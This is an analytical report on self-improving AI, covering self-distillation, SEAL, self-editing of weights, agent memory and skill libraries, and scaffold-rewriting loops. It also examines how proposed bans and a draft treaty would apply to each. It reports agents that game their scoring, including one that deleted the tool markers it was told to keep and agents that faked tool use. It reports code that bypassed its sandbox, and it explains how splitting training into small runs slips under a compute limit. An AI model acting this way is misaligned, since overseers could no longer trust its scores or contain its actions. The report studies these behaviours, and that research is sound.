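In self-distillation, the model produces the answers it learns from. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model in two roles. The teacher sees a question x together with an expert's demonstration c, and the student sees only the question. The student writes a reply, and training moves its probabilities towards those of the teacher by reducing

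L(θ) = KL( π(· | x; θ) ‖ π(· | x, c) )

Here π is the set of probabilities for possible replies, and KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. The model learns to behave the same way without the demonstration as it already does with it. Because the student trains on its own replies, the update departs less from its existing behaviour and should overwrite less of what it has already learned.

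In a test of choosing the right software tool, the model solved 42% of problems alone and all of them with a demonstration, so its answers with a demonstration were good enough to train on. Using self-distillation, one model learned chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn and kept each skill as it learned the next, while ordinary fine-tuning made it forget the earlier ones. On questions about natural disasters from after the model's original training, self-distillation scored 89% and ordinary fine-tuning 80%. Self-distillation needed about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and did not eliminate forgetting.

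O'Neill and colleagues got less encouraging results from a similar method. After twenty facts, it retained 27 to 31%, compared with 46% for direct training on varied examples. Model size may account for part of the difference. Their model had 4 billion weights. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a model with 3 billion was too weak to teach itself well, and that the method's advantage grew from four points at 7 billion to seven at 14 billion. In both studies, people still chose what the model would learn and when.

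Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, gave the model control of the lesson plan as well. Their system, SEAL, has a model write a "self-edit", which contains training data for its own next update and, in some tasks, settings such as the learning rate. SEAL works in two loops:

1. In the inner loop, the model reads new material and writes a self-edit. A fixed program trains an adapter on it, which turns the weights θ into θ′.
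2. In the outer loop, the program tests the updated model. A self-edit earns a reward of 1 if it improved performance and 0 if it did not, and further training makes the model more likely to write self-edits like the successful ones.

In the first experiment, the model had to absorb passages of text and then answer questions about them from memory. Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% correctly without any update, and only 33.5% after training on the raw passage. Training on notes that the model wrote for itself gave 39.7%. Two rounds of the outer loop improved the notes and raised accuracy to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% from training on notes by the much larger GPT-4.1. The second experiment used visual puzzles and a model with 1 billion weights. Self-edits led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, up from 20% before the outer loop. That figure comes from only eight test puzzles, with five attempts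 at each, and the researchers had picked puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right settings.

Of the methods so far, SEAL comes closest to the worry behind the bans, because its outer loop makes the model better at improving itself. Rounds after the second added little, though, and accuracy on earlier passages declined as self-edits accumulated. The researchers also supplied every passage and the questions used to grade each self-edit, and each self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate.

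These limits were partly a design choice. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that rewrites the scaffold, but that SEAL restricts it to data and settings for a fixed update procedure. Zweiger and colleagues imagine later models that decide mid-task to update their weights.

### The model reported on 5 December

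On 5 December 2026 the Polish technology site Benchmark.pl reported, in *AI potrafi poprawić samą siebie* ("AI can improve itself"), on an open language model that analyses its own errors and modifies its own parameters. The description matches an experiment that Fan, He and colleagues (2026) published in November in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave Qwen3.5-27B its own weights, its marked answers to practice mathematics problems and a place to run code. The software blocked gradients, so the model could change a weight only by writing code that replaced it.

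The model's main failing was that many of its answers hit the length limit before finishing. In one session, it compared its internal activity on answers that finished with that on answers that did not, and slightly weakened the pattern that separated them. Accuracy on new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. A simpler edit in another session raised one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type, and accuracy rose by 6.6 points on 490 problems the model had never seen.

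That result came from eight sessions. In each, the software checked proposed edits on reserved problems, and the model then submitted or withdrew them. It withdrew in five of the sessions. Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy only rose over the series, but every session began from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before. The series therefore does not show one improvement helping to produce the next. The largest gain also came with fewer unfinished answers, so the model may have improved more at finishing its answers than at mathematics. This is still a capability gain, because the edited model solves problems that the original did not.

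The results depended heavily on the model's size. Given the same tools, a version with 2 billion weights made no edit, one with 4 billion broke itself and withdrew its changes, and one with 9 billion submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The researchers expect stronger models to be better at editing themselves, and they recommend that a person confirm each new version before anyone uses it.

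In a precursor to this experiment, one model edited another. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reported on 2 November that researchers at MIT had used GPT-6 Astra to edit a Qwen model with 0.8 billion weights. The edit changed only about 0.016% of the weights, but the model's score on a standard mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. ControlAI's rule covers one AI improving another, but the Beijing wording does not.

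### The support assistant under the bans

The shop's assistant is harder to classify. The Beijing red line applies to a system that can improve itself without human approval and assistance. On a narrow reading, the assistant only answers customers, and a separate program that engineers wrote and scheduled does the improving. On a broad reading, the system includes that program, so it improves itself every night without anyone's help. The narrow reading fits ordinary speech better, because the assistant influences its retraining only through its replies. But the clause does not define where a system ends, so a regulator could choose the broad reading. The Global Call's example covers only significant improvement, so a year of nightly changes might count even if no single night's changes did.

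Under ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, the assistant is in the same position as the retrained fault detector. The rule probably doesn't cover it, unless the shop runs short of ratings and has a language model grade the chats.

The shop's engineers set the goals and methods of the nightly retraining job in advance, so the job should fall outside the British draft's offence of automated AI research, although the draft's precautions for fine-tuning could still apply. Khanna's planned ban on recursive self-improvement should not cover the assistant either, because getting better at answering questions about deliveries does not help it retrain itself.

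### Adding up the nights

Under MIRI's draft treaty, nightly retraining on users' data counts as training, and the limits depend on how many arithmetic operations it uses. The definition of training in *Article II* includes "other search/learning methods" as well as gradient-based ones, so it would probably also cover a model that rewrites its own weights.

Suppose that a large company retrains all the weights of a 70-billion-weight assistant on 1 billion tokens of conversation a day. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to compute the model's output and four to compute the gradient. The daily total is

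6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

Under *Article IV*, runs below 10²² operations need no approval or oversight, and states must report larger ones in advance. The nightly job counts as post-training, so the lower ceiling of 10²³ applies to it. Each daily run is about one twenty-fourth of the reporting threshold. If the runs were counted together, they would pass that threshold on day 24 and the post-training ceiling on day 239. Training only an adapter would move the first date to day 36. It saves only about a third of the computation, because the calculation still has to pass through all the frozen weights.

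The article sets its limits for "any training run", and no clause in it adds together successive runs on the same model. The company could count each night's training as a separate run, because each night has its own data and produces a finished model. An inspector might argue that a permanent nightly job is one continuous process and therefore one run. The company has the better argument, because a report must estimate a run's total operations before the run begins, and nobody could do that for a job with no end date.

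This gap works against the purpose of the limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a longer version of the proposal, explains that the post-training limit is meant to prevent large modifications to existing models, including those with openly released weights. A company could use as much computation as a forbidden run by splitting it into 239 permitted updates. These might achieve less than a single run, since later updates partly overwrite earlier ones, but Cursor's results suggest that frequent small updates can still move a model in a consistent direction.

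The equipment might go unnoticed too. By the proposal's estimate, 10²² operations take about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The daily run in the example would take those chips a little over seven hours at full rated speed. The treaty covers chip clusters only from just above 16 chips. Under *Article XIII*, the treaty's agency may test models from declared training, but nobody has to declare a run this small.

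A drafter could close the gap by limiting the total computation spent on one model and its descendants over a year. The omission may be an oversight, since *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* calls its text illustrative and stresses that its writers are not policymakers.

The research restrictions in *Article VIII* of the treaty have no minimum size, so they would probably cover new work on SEAL, CLaaS or self-distillation even if it used a single chip.

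The table gives the most likely reading of each text for each method, assuming that nobody reviews individual updates.

| Method | Beijing red line | *A Narrow Path* | British draft: automated research | Khanna's planned bill | MIRI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly retraining on customers' ratings | Only if the "system" includes the training job | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Allowed while each run is small |
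| Live reinforcement learning | Only if the "system" includes the training job | Covered if an AI does the scoring | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Allowed while each run is small |
| Self-distillation | Arguable, as people choose the lessons | Covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Small runs allowed; new research restricted |
| SEAL | Probably covered | Covered | Probably covered | Arguable | Small runs allowed; new research restricted |
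| A model rewriting its own weights | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered if one edit helps produce the next | Small runs allowed; new research restricted |

Limits on computing power are least effective against the last of these methods. Fan and colleagues report that each session that produced their largest gains took a few hours on one GPU. Even ten hours on an H100 at full speed would use about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is less than a tenth of the company's daily update and about 1/280 of the treaty's reporting threshold.

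## Do saved memories and skills count as self-modification?

The coding agent does no training, so limits on training cannot affect it. After a year of work, its weights are the same as on the first day, but its folder of notes has grown. In some experiments, notes like these raised success rates as much as retraining did in other experiments. Whether a ban covers the agent depends on whether its notes count as part of the system, and on what they contain.

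### From a finished task to a saved note

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, describe a memory store for agents that browse websites and repair software. The store starts empty, and every task goes through the same cycle:

1. Software converts the new task into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of past tasks.
2. The software copies the notes from the most similar past tasks into the agent's instructions.
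3. The agent attempts the task.
4. A language model reads the record of the attempt and judges whether it succeeded, without seeing the right answer.
5. The model writes new notes based on the attempt, and the software adds them to the store.

The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings q and m is the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the texts they represent have nothing in common. A request to refund an order can therefore bring up a note about cancelling one, even if the two share few words.

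Each note has a title, a one-sentence description and a few lines of advice. It leaves out details such as which button the agent clicked, because full records are too long and cluttered to reuse. Successful attempts produce strategies, and failed ones produce warnings. On a set of shopping tasks, notes from successes alone brought the success rate to 46.5%, and adding notes from failures raised it to 49.7%. The judge was right only 72.7% of the time, but the agent did about equally well when Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%.

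Summarising its notes can make an agent perform much worse. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes an agent that rewrote all its notes after every task. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored with no notes at all. In the paper's own system, ACE, the model turns lessons from each attempt into short, separate entries. Ordinary code then adds these to a growing "playbook" and removes duplicates, so the notes are never rewritten all at once. Each entry has a count of how often it has helped or misled the agent.

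Commercial products retrieve old notes in different ways. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code keeps an index file and loads its first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, at the start of every session. Longer notes are in separate files that the model opens when it needs them. The feature is on by default in local sessions, and users can read, edit or delete every file.

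ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of facts, which the model mostly saved when a user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember something. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version of the background "dreaming" process dates to April 2025, and the 2026 version also keeps memories up to date. For example, a note that a user is going to Singapore in July becomes, after the trip, a note that the user went.

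### Skill libraries

Skill libraries became well known through Voyager, an agent that plays the building game Minecraft (Wang, Xie and colleagues, *Voyager*, 2023). It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 and doesn't change the model's weights. GPT-4 proposes a task suited to the agent's current situation, such as making a stone shovel, writes a program to do it, and corrects the program using error messages from the game. Once another copy of GPT-4 confirms that the task is complete, the software saves the program under an embedding of its description. For each later task, the software retrieves the five most relevant programs.

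A skill library is more than a list of facts because new programs can call old ones. For example, a routine for crafting a tool can use an earlier routine for mining, which can make the new routine easier to write.

Wang and colleagues tested the library by moving Voyager to a new Minecraft world with an empty inventory and four tasks it had never attempted. The library mostly saved Voyager time. Voyager completed all 12 attempts with the library and 11 without it, but the average number of prompting rounds it needed, depending on the task, was 18 to 21 with the library and 26 to 36 without it. Another agent, AutoGPT, failed all 12 attempts without the library and completed four with it.

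Most current skills are folders containing a file of written instructions and sometimes scripts, templates or worked examples. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about 2 million skills in community collections. Anthropic's documentation advises users to keep short facts in the instruction file that Claude Code reads every session and to move any procedure with several steps into a skill.

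### How much stored experience helps

The studies in the table compare a model's performance with and without notes from earlier tasks, and its weights stay frozen throughout. The website tasks use working copies of shops, forums and similar sites. The app tasks involve programs such as email and file storage, and each score is the average of four measures of success.

| Study | Model and tasks | Without notes | With notes |
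|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, websites | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, websites | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, websites | 41.7% | 46.3% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, software repairs | 34.2% | 38.8% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, software repairs | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.1, apps, with correct answers to learn from | 42.4% | 59.4% |
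| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.1, apps, without correct answers | 42.4% | 57.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.1, labelling financial documents, without correct answers | 70.7% | 67.3% |

The last row shows the main condition for success, which is that the agent can tell when it has made a mistake. An agent working with apps can learn even if nobody marks its work, because a failed command is a clear sign that something went wrong. But mislabelling a financial document produces no error message, so the model drew false lessons from its own mistakes, and its notes made its performance worse.

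Success rates rose by another 2.4 to 3 points when Ouyang and colleagues let the agent attempt each website task five times and compare the attempts before writing its notes. A limit on training would not count this extra computation, because it all happens during ordinary use.

When Li and colleagues asked three agents to write skills for a task before attempting it, the agents' success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Sometimes an agent never opened the skills it had written, sometimes writing them took effort away from the task, and sometimes the agent confidently wrote bad advice. This doesn't contradict the gains in the table, because those notes came from attempts the agents had already made. But an agent with permission to write its own skills won't necessarily improve.

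Companies report larger effects than researchers do. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* quotes Rakuten, a Japanese customer, as saying that memory cut its agents' first-pass errors by 97%. This is a product announcement, and it doesn't describe how Rakuten measured the reduction, so the smaller gains in the table are better evidence.

### Can memory replace retraining?

Some people expect memory to make weight updates unnecessary for most purposes. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that an agent needs only a long context window, good summaries and detailed documentation. At the end of each task, the model writes a few short notes that it will always see and a fuller account it can look up later.

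The essay illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a model has a context window of 1 million tokens and reserves half for the task in hand. If it completes ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of permanent notes on each, the other half lasts

500,000 ÷ (10 × 1,000) = 50 days.

By then the developer may have released a better model that inherits and compresses the notes. According to the essay, the figure is pessimistic because most permanent notes could point to the documentation. The essay also suggests that people need lasting changes in the brain because their working memory holds only about ten items. A model that can hold several books at once may not need equivalent changes.

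Letta's *Continual Learning in Token Space* (2025), from a company that develops software for agents with long-term memory, puts the same idea in mathematical form. It treats an agent as a pair: weights θ and context C, which includes its instructions and notes. Over N tasks T, the agent should minimise its average loss,

L = (1/N) Σ ℓ((Cᵢ, θᵢ), Tᵢ)

where ℓ measures how badly it does on one task. Retraining lowers L by changing θ, and memory lowers it by changing C. Letta prefers the second route because people can read notes, move them to another model and restore an earlier version. O'Neill and colleagues' finding that context is more reliable than weights for facts that must survive later training supports this preference.

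The formula also makes it harder to draft a ban. If both routes can produce the same improvement, a rule that covers only one needs a justification other than the result. Possible justifications are that notes are easier to inspect or that they can't achieve as much.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a study from July, tested how much they can achieve. It compared eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Two of them changed only the text in the prompt: ACE, and a method called GEPA that repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. The others included ordinary fine-tuning, self-distillation and reinforcement learning. The best method depended on what was changing:

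- **New subjects.** The model learned tool use, then financial questions, then biology. GEPA raised its performance on finance by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. Self-distillation was the only method that finished at or above the starting level in all three subjects.
- **Changed facts.** The researchers used monthly copies of Wikipedia to test whether a model could learn what had changed without damaging what had not. GEPA learned the changes best, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Self-distillation did worse, falling from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning came closest to doing both.
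- **Slow trends.** The model had to predict from companies' annual reports whether their shares would rise. Self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on later years, from a starting point near 50%. ACE and GEPA did not learn anything that helped with later years.
- **Chains of actions.** In a copy of Gmail, each step depended on the one before, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. An ACE playbook raised the success of a model with 32 billion weights on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts took the 8-billion model from zero to 40.0%.

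The study concludes that methods that change only the prompt are not enough in most of these situations. That is fair for the two methods it tested, but both carry a single document from one stage to the next and put all of it in the prompt. With a store that retrieves only relevant notes, the finance notes could stay unchanged while the agent answers questions about biology. The results are therefore stronger evidence against one constantly revised set of instructions than against memory stores in general. The study also cautions that larger models might behave differently and that its results are not a definitive ranking.

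*Prosaic Continual Learning* itself raises a more serious objection when it concedes that with notes alone, real gains in intelligence come only with the next model. Notes can list the steps for a task, but the model must already be able to carry them out. Similarly, in the trial of the continual learning service CLaaS, examples in the context did not help a model resist manipulation, but training its weights did. One commenter on the essay agreed that memory might be enough, but thought the essay overestimated the difficulty of updating weights. If updating weights is easier than the essay suggests, developers would probably use both memory and weight updates.

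On this evidence, memory can probably replace retraining for most of what a business wants an agent to learn on the job, such as facts, preferences and local procedures. It is a weaker substitute when the model lacks the underlying skill. Letta expects developers to turn well-tested notes into training data for later models, so a note that falls outside a ban on training today could be used to change a model's weights next year.

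### The coding agent under the bans

Rules about training or parameters, such as the computing limits in MIRI's draft treaty, do not cover the coding agent. The agent could double its success rate without using any of its training allowance. The treaty's separate restrictions on research might still apply to people who invent better memory methods, if regulators count those methods as more efficient algorithms.

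The British draft is less clear. It would require precautions against "other optimisation processes" that reward dangerous skills, and the phrase isn't limited to changes in weights. GEPA and similar methods optimise prompts by testing one version after another, so the phrase could well include them. It fits much less well for an agent that occasionally writes down a build command. The draft's offence of automated AI research should not apply to such an agent, because its purpose is to write its team's software.

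The Beijing red line is the most likely to cover saved memories and skills, because the IDAIS statement does not mention weights. Whether it does depends largely on whether they count as part of the system. Many researchers would include them. Letta defines an agent as weights plus context, and *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, counts memory and skill libraries as part of continual learning. Companies use similar language in their marketing. Anthropic announced the feature that reorganises its agents' memories under the heading "Build self-improving agents with dreaming". Such marketing would make it awkward for a company to tell a regulator that its product does not improve itself.

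The company could still argue that it has the human approval and assistance that the red line requires. Claude Code saves corrections that users give it, and a correction is a kind of assistance. But explicit approval is harder to show for a feature that is on by default, since some users may never have decided whether to use it. The question of whether one general permission would be enough also applies to changes to weights and code.

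Senator Sanders's bill might also cover the agent because its wording includes systems that someone can easily modify to reach human-level ability. Copying a folder of skills onto a computer is about as easy as a modification can be. If a frozen model fell just short of the threshold and a public skill library raised it above, the bill's wording would seem to cover the model even if its developer had never seen the library.

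### Does a notebook improve anybody?

A defender of the coding agent might reply that its memory store is like a notebook. Writing down a telephone number doesn't make someone more intelligent, and without the notebook they are exactly as they were before. Deleting the memory store likewise leaves the model unchanged.

The second part of this reply would also imply that training an adapter isn't training, since an operator can remove an adapter and leave the original model unchanged. But it plainly is training. Customers, and anyone the agent might harm, are affected by what it can do with its notes available. Whether the notes make it more capable depends on their content.

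If the memory store contains a user's name, the agent can greet the user by name, but it can't do anything it couldn't have done if the user had typed the name again. OpenAI's examples of memory are mostly of this kind, such as ChatGPT giving more suitable advice because it remembers which camera someone owns or that they are vegetarian. These notes are useless to anyone else. If this counted as self-improvement, so would almost every product that saves user settings, so the notebook reply succeeds here.

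If the store contains a site's procedures, such as how to find old orders in a particular shop's system, the agent completes more tasks than before, sometimes many more. Anthropic reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, after its agents began to remember workarounds for file types and the quirks of particular tools. This is an improvement in the ordinary sense, but it may be of little use elsewhere. New employees become more productive in the same way when they learn where a company keeps its files.

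Ouyang and colleagues' results suggest that such lessons transfer only modestly. On the 29 website tasks that each involved several sites, each of the three models completed only one or two more with memory than without it. In a separate test on unfamiliar kinds of website, memory raised the share of steps at which Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right action from 31.9% to 36.6%, but the share of whole tasks it completed rose only from 1.0% to 1.6%. Most of the overall gain therefore seems to have come from familiarity with particular sites. The Global Call's example of a rule covers only significant improvement, and a regulator could reasonably decide that such knowledge does not qualify.

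Finally, suppose the store contains a general problem-solving method. One note in ReasoningBank began as advice to look for navigation links. As the agent gained experience, the note became advice to use the available search tools and filters, and later to compare the results with everything the task required. The last advice applies to nearly any task. If such a note raises success rates on unfamiliar work, the system has become more capable, and it makes little practical difference that the improvement is in a text file.

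A method for writing better notes goes further still, because it helps produce the next improvement. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system designed to revise the skills an agent uses to write context for a model. The system reached higher accuracy on its training tasks than ACE with about a fifth as many trial runs. Khanna's planned ban on recursive self-improvement probably would not cover the ordinary coding agent, but it might cover this system, even though the system's method for learning is also stored as text.

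One folder can contain all these kinds of notes, so a rule that exempted "memory" as a category would exempt the general methods along with the names. A narrower exemption would have to specify which content it covers. Claude Code shows that developers can at least try to restrict what an agent saves. An earlier version of its documentation, Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, listed debugging insights and workflow habits among the things the model would record. The current version lists facts about the user, corrections and confirmed approaches, ongoing work, and places to find information, and it states that the model skips debugging fixes. But the model decides what fits these descriptions, and an approach the user confirmed could easily be a general method.

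### Shared skills and skills written by people

Claude Code's automatic notes stay on one machine, but Anthropic's service for building agents lets many agents use the same memory store. A company can make a store read-only for some agents, and a log records which agent and session produced each memory. If a thousand agents read from one store, a single new entry could change how all of them behave, much as a weight update would. The change might also take effect faster, since nobody has to train or release a new model.

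This kind of sharing could bring the coding agent under ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, which objects to AIs that improve other AIs. When AutoGPT solved tasks with Voyager's library, one AI system's work had improved another. The Beijing red line also covers systems that can make exact copies of themselves. If an agent consists of weights and context, as Letta proposes, then an agent that copies its store to a second machine running the same model has come close to copying itself. The scientists in Beijing were probably thinking of a system that escapes its operator's control, but their wording does not require an escape.

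Skills written by people raise none of these problems, and so far they have produced more reliable gains than skills that agents write before attempting a task. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 87 professional tasks. Skills written and selected by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% and improved every combination. The gain can be larger than the difference between two models. In the same scaffold, GLM 5.1 with skills solved 58.4% of the tasks, while GPT-5.5 without them solved 51.5%.

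A ban on self-improvement would not cover these gains, because a person supplied the improvement. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent a loop that runs without people, but less sense if the aim is to limit what systems can do, since a file has the same effect on an agent whoever wrote it. The British draft is closer to the second aim, because it makes it an offence to deliberately improve a dangerous skill. In Li and colleagues' tests, skills raised success on cybersecurity tasks from 29.5% to 48.4%. Many such tasks are defensive, but a person could commit the offence just by writing an effective skill for autonomous attacks on computers.

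Public skill collections are less useful to agents than their size suggests. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents on 84 SkillsBench tasks while they searched a collection of 34,000 skills for help. When the collection did not include the skills chosen for those tasks, the agents did little better than with no skills. They often failed to open the right skill even when it was directly available. Li and colleagues found that agents usually did open the skills supplied with a task, perhaps because the team's latest tests used newer models. Searching a large collection is still difficult, but better search software could make existing skills much more useful to every agent without any retraining or new skills.

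## Does an agent that rewrites its own prompts or code count?

The coding agent adds notes to a folder and leaves its own program alone. The self-editing agent rewrites its own prompts, tools and code. Its weights stay fixed too, but it is the plainest case of a system improving itself, because it keeps an edit only if its test score rises. Scaffold rewriting of this kind is a short loop:

```
best = starting agent
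best_score = score of best on the test tasks

repeat until the budget runs out:
    candidate = copy of best, with its prompts, tools or code edited
    score = score of candidate on the test tasks
    if score > best_score:
        best = candidate
        best_score = score
```

The pseudocode doesn't specify what makes the edit. If a separate, fixed program makes it, the loop improves an agent but doesn't get better at improving it. If `best` edits itself, an edit that makes it better at programming may also help it write the next edit.

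### Rewriting the prompt

The narrowest methods change only the prompt. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that keeps a pool of different versions of an agent's prompts. In each round, the software picks one version, runs it on a few tasks and gives a language model the full record, including the agent's reasoning and any error messages. The model works out which instruction caused the failures and rewrites it. If the new prompt does better on the same tasks, the software adds it to the pool and scores it on a larger set of tasks.

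GEPA chooses which version to edit from those that score best on at least one task, favouring those that lead on many. On four sets of tasks, this raised the average score of Qwen3-8B by 12.4 points. Always editing the version with the highest overall score raised it by only 6.1, because the search kept refining one idea that had stopped improving.

GEPA raised the same model's average score across six sets of tasks from 45.2 to 54.9, while reinforcement learning, which changes weights, raised it to 48.9. GEPA used about 3,900 practice attempts per set, and reinforcement learning used 24,000. Reinforcement learning did better on competition mathematics, scoring 38.0 to GEPA's 32.0.

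Agrawal and colleagues also ran the loop in reverse, rewarding prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail. The resulting prompt added some trivia, such as that honey never spoils, and cut the model's accuracy on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%. A rule that treated all prompt edits as minor would therefore be a mistake.

### Improving the improver

GEPA never edits GEPA. An earlier system did apply its method to itself. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with an "improver", a short program that asks GPT-4 for better versions of a piece of code and returns the one that scores highest. They then gave the improver its own code to improve. If Iₜ is the improver after t rounds and L is the language model, then

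Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here û measures an improver's quality as the average score of the solutions it produces on a set of practice tasks. The practice task was to recover a hidden rule from strings of bits, some of them wrongly labelled. Average scores rose over the rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. GPT-3.5 sometimes made changes that damaged the improver's code, whereas Mixtral's changes were mostly small and harmless, and its scores fell more gradually.

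Zelikman and colleagues wrote that this was "not full recursive self-improvement", because the language model itself did not change. They also saw one program score an accuracy of over 1,000% by returning its answers in a format that the scoring code mishandled. In a separate test, GPT-4 wrote 10,000 edits to the improver, and 0.42% of them appeared to bypass the sandbox, a restriction on what the code could do when it ran. An explicit warning made no significant difference. Comments in the code typically gave efficiency as the reason for the bypass.

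### From proofs to tests

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter kind of self-rewriting program in 2003. The machine in *Gödel Machines* may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its software, what is known about its surroundings and a goal that the user has chosen. According to Schmidhuber's short account in *2006* (2007), a proof searcher then works through pairs of programs and proofs until it finds a proof that one of the programs would rewrite the machine to serve the goal better, and that making the change now is better than searching for an alternative.

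Nobody can prove in advance that an edit will improve an agent built on a language model. A tool for running tests might help one model and hinder another, and the only practical way to find out is to try it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one behind ACE) therefore replaced the proof with a test score. This makes the method usable but removes the guarantee, since a score can rise through luck or because the edit interfered with the test.

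The Darwin Gödel Machine starts from one simple coding agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round has four steps:

1. The software picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent writes that improvement into a copy of its own code.
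4. The software tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if its score has fallen.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working agents already descended directly from it. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no descendants has a weight of 0.5. After nine descendants its weight is 0.05, about the same as that of an untried agent that solves only a fifth of the tasks. The loop therefore returns to weak agents that may lead somewhere. On the way to its best agent, it passed through two whose scores were lower than their parents'.

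Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best human-designed, open-source agent that SWE-bench's organisers had checked by then scored 51.0% on the same SWE-bench tasks. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Most of the edits were ordinary engineering. One agent had a tool that overwrote whole files and replaced it with one that swapped a single passage. Later agents made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

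Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The Polyglot scores in the table come from a small subset of the exercises.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the best agent becomes a parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive; each edit builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

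When the original agent made every edit, the loop still achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 gained on Polyglot. Most of the gain thus came from repeated trial and selection, and the rest from agents becoming better at editing themselves. The share from better self-editing is uncertain because the team reported repeat runs of the full method only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7%.

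The same team then used the loop to stop agents from pretending to use tools, for example by describing successful tests that had never run. The scoring program looked for special markers that the agent's software wrote whenever it used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was faking. One agent reduced the faking without cheating and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another deleted the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave the markers alone, and scored a perfect 2.0 after two edits. These agents could not see the scoring program while they edited themselves. Cheating was more common in runs where agents could see it.

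### The successors of 2026

Other groups have built similar loops. The Self-Improving Coding Agent edits its whole codebase, and *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that its score on part of SWE-bench rose from 17% to 53%. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) says the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent's promise by the performance of all its descendants. These loops finish their search before anyone uses the result. Live-SWE-Agent is closer to a product that changes in use, because it rewrites its own tools at runtime, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

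*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain. Earlier loops showed the editing agent a single failure, but this one also lets it compare one agent's records on two tasks, or two agents' records on the same task, which makes it easier to tell a recurring weakness from a chance failure. With the weights of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B frozen, the score on Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.3%, higher than GPT-5's. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9% with the same number of edits and tests.

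In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the loop to AI research. Their system, AIDE², rewrites an agent whose tasks include training models and improving other agents' scaffolds. In eight days it proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 achieved by a commercial agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs kept two and four rewrites.

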